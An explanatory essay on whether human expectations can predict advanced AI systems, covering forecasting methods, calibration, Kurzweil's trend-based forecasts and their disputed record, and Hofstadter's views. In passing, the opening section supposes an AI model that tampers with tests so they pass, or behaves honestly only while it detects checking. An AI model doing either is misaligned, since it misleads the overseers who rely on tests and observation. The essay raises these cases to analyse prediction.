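# Can human expectations reliably predict the behaviour of advanced AI systems?

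## What is being predicted, and what makes a prediction reliable

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) range from forecasts of the year in which machines will match human experts to a user's hunch that a chatbot will get a sum right. Many decisions depend on them. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, betting that more computing power will keep producing better systems. An office worker who gives a task to an AI assistant and does not check the answer is relying on a prediction that it will be right. Courts dealing with damage caused by an AI system have to ask whether anyone could have foreseen it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but may act only after the harm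 has happened if they wait for conclusive data.

How far anyone can trust an expectation about AI depends first on what it is an expectation of.

### Five things one may try to predict

Take AI systems that repair faults in software. Someone might want to know:

- when any such system will be able to repair a large program without help (the date at which a capability arrives, a capability being what a system can do when it tries);
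- whether a particular system will manage a particular repair;
- which lines of the program it will change, and in what order (its exact actions);
- what state the program will be in after the system has worked on it for a month (the result);
- whether the system, if the repair proves too hard, will admit this or tamper with the tests so that they pass, and why (its dispositions).

People often answer one of these questions with evidence that bears on another. For example, a system's average score is a poor guide to whether it will succeed at a particular task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field devoted to such forecasts, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. System A's performance depends on how winding the road is and system B's depends on fog, so a passenger who knows the route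 or the weather can judge whether to get in. The failures of systems E and F follow no simple pattern, so a passenger has only the average to judge by.

An AI system can also complete a task without achieving the intended result. A language model may write a marketing speech that follows its outline perfectly but leads to no sales.

The gap between predicting a system's actions and predicting their results is wider still. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay named after the novelist Vernor Vinge and posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move. But they knew it would steer towards winning positions because they had built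 it to win, so they could predict the end of the game better than the moves that led there. If nobody knows what a system is aiming at, its skill does not make the result easier to predict.

That is one reason to treat propensities separately. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it *tends* to do. More ability never hurts on a test, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A timid system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so both miss the best average payoff even if they can do the arithmetic. The standard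 model of test results gives the probability of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a sets how steep the curve is. For a propensity of strength θ, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

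Romero and colleagues tested this on six families of language models, using instructions to push each model towards an extreme, such as caution or recklessness. Measurements of tendencies on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and measurements of capabilities and tendencies together predicted better than either alone. They found this gain for the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, on tests in which half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, but it was not general. The researchers had also induced the tendencies themselves. It is harder to find out what a model tends to do without such instructions, and harder still to find out why. One system may be honest because training has made honesty a stable habit, and another because it detects that someone is checking, and their behaviour will look the same until the checking stops.

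So an expectation that is useful for one of these purposes can be worthless for another. For example, a forecaster could correctly predict the year in which an AI system will be able to do an accountant's job without knowing whether it will falsify the accounts.

### Where expectations come from

Most expectations about AI draw on one of three sources, or on a mixture of them.

People often predict AI progress by extending trends. By the end of 2025, researchers had estimated that the complexity of the software tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would increase eightfold in about 21 months. This prediction depends on the rate holding, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reasons why it might not. A shortage of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. A trend in capabilities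 also can't be used to predict how AI systems will be disposed to behave.

People reason by analogy with human minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations of why they do this so easily. Their own mental life is the most readily available model, and a social species needs to read intentions to survive. Some researchers add that evolution favoured seeing intentions even where there are none, because mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than the reverse. In a classic experiment, people who watched an animation of triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Language makes this tendency much stronger, because until recently almost everything that could hold a varied conversation was a person.

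People also generalise from AI systems they have used. A student who does homework with a chatbot gradually learns where it goes wrong. This is the most direct evidence of the three, but it goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, and it transfers poorly from one kind of task to another. At the end of 2025, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture. A person who can answer such questions can be relied on to count objects, so experience with people is a bad guide to how far experience with AI will generalise.

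Comparison with humans can go wrong in two opposite directions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe both. Anthropomorphism means crediting a system with human traits without sufficient grounds. The usual example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966: users took it to understand them and feel for them on the strength of quite superficial verbal cues. Anthropocentric bias means judging a system by human standards without sufficient grounds, so that one dismisses a non-human way of doing something. Suppose that a network has learned a general method of addition, one that works on numbers it has never met but that no human would use. Someone who concludes that it cannot really add, because people do it differently, has made this mistake. (If the network had merely memorised a table of sums,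 the conclusion would be fair.)

The two errors skew predictions in opposite directions. ELIZA's users would have expected far too much of it, while the critic of the adding network will expect too little and be repeatedly surprised by new abilities. A person who avoids one error can still make the other, since someone determined not to be fooled by fluent talk may start to discount real ability.

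### How developers make a language model, and what an agent adds

Today's AI assistants are based on language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, that developers train to predict the next piece of text. The weights start out random. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network text, often trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the network gives a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training raises the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁), where uᵢ is a token and k is the number of earlier tokens the model uses. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. No one labels or explains the text. The network learns grammar, facts and relations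 between ideas because these help it predict the next token. The result is a base model, which continues a text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good answers. They also collect people's judgements of its answers and reward the kind that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can give the reward, say +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. Post-training also helps to determine the model's persona, a character with traits and aims that the model can simulate in text. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether pre-training or post-training matters more, and whether post-training does much beyond making the model's existing knowledge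 easier to use. If a model's behaviour comes mostly from pre-training, human writing should be a fair guide to what it will do, but if post-training matters more, it makes more sense to look at the rewards. In either case, developers choose the data and the rewards but not the behaviour itself, so they have to test the finished model to find out how it behaves.

A chatbot replies and waits for the next message, whereas an agent acts, observes the result and adapts. The textbook describes an agent as a language model plus a harness (also called scaffolding), the code that calls the model repeatedly, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model. An agent may therefore take many steps before a person looks at its work, which leaves people fewer chances to step in before a mistake does harm. Its behaviour is also harder to predict, because one odd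 step early on changes the situation in which the model takes all the later ones, and because the same model may do well in one harness and badly in another.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast is hard to grade. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or unlucky. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen.

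The usual measure of a forecaster's record comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. In its common modern form the Brier score is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Saying 50% costs 0.25 every time. (Brier added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's.)

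Under this rule, a forecaster who overstates or understates the chance of an event has a higher expected penalty than one who states it accurately. Suppose the true chance is 90%. A forecast of 90% has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A forecast of 100% receives no penalty nine times out of ten and a penalty of 1 the tenth time, an average of 0.10. A forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.13. In general, if the true chance is p, the expected penalty for forecasting f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p.

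A reliable source of expectations has to be calibrated and also has to tell cases apart better than a simple base rate does. In Brier's example, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, without any idea of which days would be wet. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored better, at just under 0.1. Similarly, if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a 5% chance, the observer is certain to be well calibrated without having learned anything about chess.

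This standard is easiest to apply to AI systems' success on particular tasks, where one can collect thousands of forecasts and check every one. It is harder to apply to forecasts of when a capability will arrive, because each capability arrives only once and people argue about whether it has. Forecasts of dangerous conduct are hard to compare because such conduct can be rare. If a system does something disastrous in one case out of a thousand, a forecaster who always says "never" scores 0.001, and one who knows the exact rate scores 0.000999. The scores are almost the same, although the difference between the two forecasts may be what people most need to know.

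### Five positions

Writers on AI disagree about which expectations can meet such a standard:

- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, holds that technological progress follows a regular trend, so that one can forecast roughly when machines will reach human abilities.
- Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, long expected human thought to be very hard for machines to match, and later changed his mind.
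- A third view is that AI minds need not resemble human minds, which would make human psychology a poor guide to their aims and methods.
- Others argue that nobody can predict smarter or emergent systems in advance, either because foreseeing their choices would take equal intelligence or because new behaviour shows itself only when the system runs.
- The fifth position is that AI trained on human writing behaves like the human characters in that writing, so that what people know about people does carry over.

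## Kurzweil's view that progress follows a trend and can be forecast

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, had concluded that most inventions fail because they reach the market too early or too late. Around 1980 he began collecting data on how fast technologies improve, so that he could design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, recalls that he had hoped only to make educated guesses and was startled by how smooth the resulting curves were. He has since published dated predictions based on them in a series of books, beginning with *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990).

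### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls this trend the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) writes that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For example, engineers use today's computers to design the next generation of chips. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period (1, 2, 4, 8) and linearly when it rises by the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4).

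Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, adds a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the rate of growth rises. As evidence, he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, using 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

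No technology improves forever, but Kurzweil argues that progress in computing continues because it doesn't depend on any one kind of hardware. The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors can't shrink below the size of a few atoms, and Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. In his account, each kind of hardware improves quickly and then levels off, which gives engineers more reason to look for a replacement. When they could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper in the 1950s, they turned to transistors. By his count, the integrated circuits of Moore's law were the fifth kind of hardware to continue the broader trend, which goes back to the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census.

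Some people in the industry had a simpler explanation. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", which would mean that chip-makers kept to the schedule because they had all planned around it. That can't explain why the price of computing was already falling in the decades before there was a chip industry, through two world wars and the Great Depression. But Kurzweil chose the 49 machines himself, and five successful changes of hardware don't guarantee that the next one will succeed.

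In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argues that the overall power of information technology is predictable, even though it is close to impossible to predict which company or technical standard will win. He compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas very well. The analogy is only partly convincing. A gas is predictable because the individual differences among its enormous number of molecules cancel out, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and a chip shortage or a new law could affect all of them at once.

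### Why linear intuition misleads

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming progress will continue at its present pace. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so recent experience seems to support this assumption. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates this with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. He comes home a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish, because seven doublings have multiplied the pads by 128.

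The Human Genome Project is a real example. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many thought the rest would take a century or more. But if the amount transcribed each year doubles, the total after n years is 2ⁿ − 1 ten-thousandths, which passes 10,000, the whole genome, in the fourteenth year. In 2003 the project announced that it had finished.

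Kurzweil extends this reasoning from things one can count to progress in general. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. When a Nobel laureate said on a panel that self-replicating machines built from molecular parts were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years' worth of progress at the current rate, but said that this would take only 25 calendar years. His sum seems to credit each decade with the rate reached at its end: 10 years at double speed, 10 at four times and 5 at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. Done for a whole century, the same sum gives 20,460, which is close to his claim that the twenty-first century will see 20,000 years of progress. (If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000.)

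The 25 years have passed, and no one has built such a machine. The genome forecast worked because researchers could count the letters they had transcribed and see the number doubling. But there is no agreed unit for "a year of progress", so nobody can check whether the rate of progress doubles every decade or how much progress a particular invention needs.

### From doublings to dates

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, or roughly a thousand, so 30 doublings multiply it by roughly a billion. On the main trend, a billionfold gain therefore takes 30 years at one doubling a year, or 45 years at one every eighteen months.

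Kurzweil's own figures show that the trend has been steady and that forecasts based on it depend heavily on the assumed rate. He calculates that the computing power a dollar could buy grew by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016, which is 31.4 doublings in 47 years, or one every eighteen months. He also reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing his 2024 book as it did in 2005, which is about 13.5 doublings in some 18 years, or one every sixteen months. In 2005 he had put the pace at about one doubling a year, which would have made the gain 262,000-fold. Growth did continue exponentially, as he said it would, but the total gain was less than a twentieth of what his stated rate implied, and the doubling time had not continued to shrink.

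In 2005, Kurzweil described a route to human-level AI that depended on both hardware and software. He estimated that a machine would need about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of every region of the brain, and he expected supercomputers to reach this speed around 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2020. For the software, he relied on brain scanning. He said its resolution was doubling every year and expected it to give scientists working models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. With both in place, he predicted, a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which.

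Dates derived in this way can be roughly right despite large mistakes. Some estimates of the brain's computing power were a hundred times lower than Kurzweil's, but a factor of 100 is only 6.6 doublings. It moves the date at which the hardware becomes available by less than seven years if computing power doubles every year, or by ten years if it doubles every eighteen months. A mistake about the growth rate matters much more, because its effect accumulates every year.

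The software's arrival is harder to forecast, since no curve measures how close researchers are to understanding intelligence. The advances that made 2029 look plausible came from neural networks trained on large amounts of data, not from scanning brains as Kurzweil had expected. His 2024 book still makes a good case that he was right that hardware was the bottleneck. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer neural network, told Kurzweil that adding more layers would overcome its limitations, but researchers could not afford to train networks with many layers on enough data until the 2010s.

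The date of 2045 is for the Singularity, Kurzweil's term for a time when technology changes so fast that people without enhanced brains can't keep up. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs the calculation:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
- The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, which will buy at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
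- All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new computers will match them.
- By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new computers will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

The last step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, is a billionfold gain, or 30 doublings, in about 14 years, so computing power per dollar would have to double roughly every six months. At the sixteen-month pace that Kurzweil reported in 2024, the step would take 40 years and end in the early 2070s. Unlike his date for human-level AI, his date for the Singularity therefore depends on the doubling time shrinking again.

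AI Impacts also questions Kurzweil's threshold of a billion. If the machines produced each year in the early 2030s equal the whole of humanity, that already seems disruptive enough, and he gives no reason why the real break should come only after a further billionfold gain. The group adds that he shows brain science improving quickly but never converts that speed into a number of years.

### What a trend in computing leaves open

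Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not show what AI systems will be able to do in a given year. Kurzweil recounts that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called describing the content of an image one of the hardest things to ask of a machine and estimated that it was at least two decades away. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it. Kurzweil reasonably takes this as evidence that experts underestimate progress, but his own curves did not show that it would happen in November 2014 either.

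A trend in computing is even less useful for predicting conduct, meaning what a system does when it is free to choose among actions, but Kurzweil has made predictions about that too. In his 2001 essay he expected superhuman intelligences to look to ordinary people like "transcendent servants", meeting human needs with a trivial part of their capacity. A 2011 review of his 1999 book on the website Fourmilab called it "dubious in the extreme" that people today could understand the goals of minds 10²⁴ times as capable as a human brain. The price of computing is no evidence for Kurzweil's expectation. By 2024 he was more cautious, and wrote that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity.

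### The dispute over his record

Kurzweil has made his predictions specific enough for other people to grade, which few futurists do. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that singling out seven was unfair because he had made 108, and that 89 of these were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. In his full review that October, he divided the same forecasts into 147 predictions and gave himself a score of 86%.

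Stuart Armstrong, a researcher dissatisfied with the existing ratings, organised an independent check. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) describes how he split the text about 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, also gave ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. They found more than half of these predictions plainly false.

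| Judges | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

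Much of the difference between the 30% and 94% scores that judges gave the same book comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people clipped music players to their sleeves and carried phones in their pockets, and these devices are both personal and computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a network. He rated this "essentially correct", counting the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen.

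John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, criticized this way of scoring in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). In 2005 Kurzweil had told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small. Rennie argued that if smartphones and tablets make that prediction true, it was already true when Kurzweil made it, since smartphones had been on sale for years. He also pointed out that Kurzweil objected to "myopic" readings of his words but defended other predictions on their exact wording. For example, when critics said that hardly anyone used displays that project images onto the eye, Kurzweil answered that he had only said there would be some.

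Critics also disputed Kurzweil's dates. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, which one critic called "laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building such a machine and would switch it on in 2012. Each was partly right. The fastest computer in late 2010 had only about an eighth of the predicted speed, but if speed doubles every year, that is a delay of three years. Kurzweil argues that his critics had said these things would take centuries or never happen, not that he was a few years out. In a film he made about the Singularity, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future was correct.

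This defence is reasonable in an argument about whether human-level AI is possible at all, but it doesn't work for the purpose that led Kurzweil to make forecasts. He says inventors fail because of bad timing, and a company that launched a product around 2000 for a market that appeared in 2012 would have gone out of business.

The independent judges may have been too harsh. Readers of Armstrong's post suggested that some volunteers had not heard of products that already existed, and that strangers will read a vague sentence less generously than its author does. They also noticed problems that could raise or lower the score. Some statements were trivial, such as the prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional, and others overlapped, so a single forecast about chips could count several times. A futurist was more sympathetic in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*,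 where he called Kurzweil's scoring "essentially sound". He reported that 66% of his own forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22% essentially correct, but he too had graded them himself.

Because Kurzweil gave no probabilities, nobody can check his calibration directly. If his statements are treated as certainties and the undecided ones are left out, the nine volunteers' verdicts give him a Brier score of about 0.52, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by giving every statement a 50% chance. That comparison is harsh, since many of the statements would have seemed unlikely to most people in 1999. Armstrong thought that even 30% accuracy was far better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". That seems about right, since he saw more of the future than most people did, but anyone who believed his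 predictions as confidently as he stated them would have been wrong about half the time.

### Which predictions failed

Kurzweil's record only roughly fits the pattern one might expect, with his best forecasts in computing, where he has a measured trend, and his worst in social life and health. Some of his clearest successes are about what computers can do and how people use them. His 1990 book predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He expected portable computers to overtake desktop machines by 2009, and worldwide laptop sales passed desktop sales in 2008. His forecast of a worldwide information network also came true, although Rennie notes that millions of French people were already buying train tickets and sending messages through Minitel, a national network, in the 1980s.

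But many of the failures were about computing too. Kurzweil expected chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon. He repeatedly expected virtual reality to become part of everyday life long before it did. A reader who had graded the earlier predictions thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. After skimming the predictions for 2019, the same reader thought this was even truer of them. Speech recognition and machine translation, for instance, did come into everyday use, though mostly in the late 2010s. A falling price for computing doesn't determine which material or gadget will succeed, and Kurzweil predicted such things even though he had said himself that they are unpredictable.

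Kurzweil's forecasts about health were poor. He wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, but the actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years a year. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that it would take five to ten years, because researchers had already done it in mice by blocking a gene. No such drug arrived in that time, and the weight-loss drugs that came into wide use about twenty years later work mainly by reducing appetite. The cost of reading genes fell exponentially, but a new drug still had to go through years of human trials.

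Predictions about social life often failed even when the technology was ready. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to take place remotely by 2019. The volunteers marked both predictions false. Within months of that date, the COVID-19 pandemic had made both true in many countries. Video calls had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person. His other misses included intelligent roads, and schools in which software did most of the teaching. These examples are only suggestive, since a statistical search for clusters in the 2019 ratings found no dominant pattern.

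### His current forecast

Kurzweil has not changed his two main dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives them as 2029 for an AI that can do everything any human can do, and 2045 for a billionfold increase in intelligence as people merge with machines. When he first published the 2029 date in 1999, many observers thought machines would never get there. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date. The consensus later moved to as early as 2026, and Kurzweil joked in his 2024 book that this put him among the people who expect slow progress.

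However, he predicts more than one milestone for 2029. Passing the Turing test requires only conversation, while doing everything that any human can do would include plumbing and surgery. Kurzweil connects the two by arguing that a machine able to pass a strict version of the test would already be far better than the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this to seem human. Critics could accept that a machine had passed and still deny that it could do everything people can. The narrower claim, at least, has detailed rules for testing it, which Kurzweil and the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor agreed on in 2002 when they bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass by 2029. Kurzweil would lose the bet if the first machine to pass did so in 2033.

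## Hofstadter's view that human thought would be very hard to match

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, thought forecasters like Kurzweil badly underestimated the human mind. His first book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), won a Pulitzer Prize and led some of its readers into computer science. For about forty years he expected machines with real intelligence to be very far off, but language models made him think they might be close. He explained his reasons both before and after he changed his mind, so readers can see where his original expectation came from and what was wrong with it.

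### Minds made of mindless parts

In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter said his interest in the mind began in his youth. His youngest sister had brain damage, and when he started reading a book about the brain, he realised that a physical object produces everything people think of as themselves. At 14 or 15 he read about a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which gave him an idea of how this might work.

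Gödel studied a formal system, a set of symbols and rules for proving statements about numbers. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that the system could express claims about proofs as claims about numbers. He then built a formula, with code number g, that amounts to "no proof exists of the formula with code number g". The formula is ordinary arithmetic, but when decoded it means "I have no proof". Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had designed the system to keep out statements that refer to themselves, but Gödel found a way to make one within it.

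Hofstadter came to see the brain in a similar way. At one level it is a collection of molecules obeying the laws of chemistry, and at another its activity represents the world, including the person whose brain it is. He called this kind of structure a strange loop, in which moving up or down through the levels of a hierarchy unexpectedly leads back to the start. Coy (2026), in *The Book That Changed How We Think About Thinking*, recalls one of the illustrations in Hofstadter's book, M. C. Escher's picture of two hands drawing each other. In Hofstadter's theory, a self is a strange loop because a brain's model of the world contains a model of the brain's owner, and that inner model affects what the owner does next.

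In one of the book's dialogues, an ant colony called Aunt Hillary holds witty conversations with an anteater. The anteater follows her thoughts by watching the trails the ants form, but no ant understands the conversation. Hofstadter's point is that a mind emerges from neurons even though they don't understand anything either. If so, the parts of a mind needn't be alive, and he never doubted that a computer could have a mind in principle.

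Hofstadter expected human thought to be hard to match in practice because he believed that people think by making analogies, which means seeing that two different situations have the same essence. His research group studied this with puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after z. A literal-minded solver might put in a d and answer xyd. A more imaginative one notices that xyz stands at the end of the alphabet as abc stands at the beginning, reverses the rule, and replaces the first letter with the one before it, which gives wyz. This solver has to let "last" slip into "first" and "next" into "previous", and has to sense that this is a good moment to do so. Hofstadter called concepts that can slip in this way fluid.

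The computers Hofstadter had learned to program around 1960 were so rigid that a single typing error could ruin a program. He told Kim that AI seemed to him the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid, and that he thought it would take hundreds of years to produce anything even remotely like a human mind. He imagined machines slowly approaching the human level but never passing it.

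Hofstadter got the figure of hundreds of years by comparing how subtle people seemed with how rigid computers were at the time. Nothing in his theory of strange loops leads to it. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a Physics World review of his later book *I Am a Strange Loop*, complained that his account of consciousness did not enable anyone to write an AI program. This is also a problem for forecasting, because someone without a plan for building a system can't estimate how much work is left and can only say that the job looks big.

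### The chess prediction

Hofstadter made one testable prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He ended a chapter with ten questions about AI and gave speculative answers, which he described as personal opinions that might change. One question was whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no. He thought a program might one day beat everyone at chess, but that it would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If asked to play, it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

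This prediction fits his view of thought. If grandmasters see a chess position in the fluid way that people see everything else, a machine would need most of a human mind to match them. But in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Friedel (2026) notes in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that this was the first time a machine had won such a match under standard tournament conditions. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, and it could not discuss poetry or anything else. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, judged the prediction refuted and recalled that it had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

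Deep Blue surprised McDermott as well as Hofstadter. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling his AI class, only a year before the match, that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He was wrong only about the date, whereas Hofstadter had been wrong about what kind of machine could play that well.

Hofstadter had already begun to revise his opinion in February 1996, when Deep Blue won the opening game of an earlier match that Kasparov went on to win. He told The Spokesman-Review that the win was a watershed but had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." In October 1997 Stanford University announced symposia on whether such programs model human thought or use tricks to get similar results. One of the speakers, the computer scientist Monroe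 Newborn, argued that Deep Blue did think when it played.

When a machine does something that supposedly requires a mind, people can raise their opinion of the machine or lower their opinion of the task. Hofstadter lowered his opinion of chess, and he was surely right about Deep Blue. But someone can respond this way every time a machine succeeds. Hofstadter knew the danger, because his own book quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Chess had also shown that his sense of which tasks need general intelligence was unreliable, which was a reason to be less sure about translation and conversation too. He seems to have drawn that conclusion only much later.

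He was also unimpressed on principle, because he wanted to know what thinking is. James Somers's 2013 profile of him in *The Atlantic*, quoted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), describes how AI researchers turned to making machines perform by any means available while Hofstadter kept asking that question. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in a passage that appears in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He wanted to know how Kasparov understands a chessboard, and Deep Blue's play didn't explain that. This is a fair complaint about the science of the mind, but it is irrelevant to predicting what machines will be able to do, since a program can beat Kasparov without explaining how he thinks.

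Hofstadter found music harder to dismiss. In 1979 he expected a computer to write beautiful music one day, but not soon, because he thought a program would first need emotions as complex as a person's. In the 1990s the composer David Cope's program Emmy (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), which had no emotions, composed pieces in the styles of Bach and Chopin using patterns it had extracted from their works. Hofstadter called his essay about it "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—And Doing My Best Not to Flinch".

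### His quarrel with Kurzweil and Moravec

In 2000 Hofstadter organised a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The speakers included Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected robots to overtake people by about 2050. Hofstadter took their views seriously enough to debate them but was not persuaded. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist* he said their books mixed good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to tell them apart.

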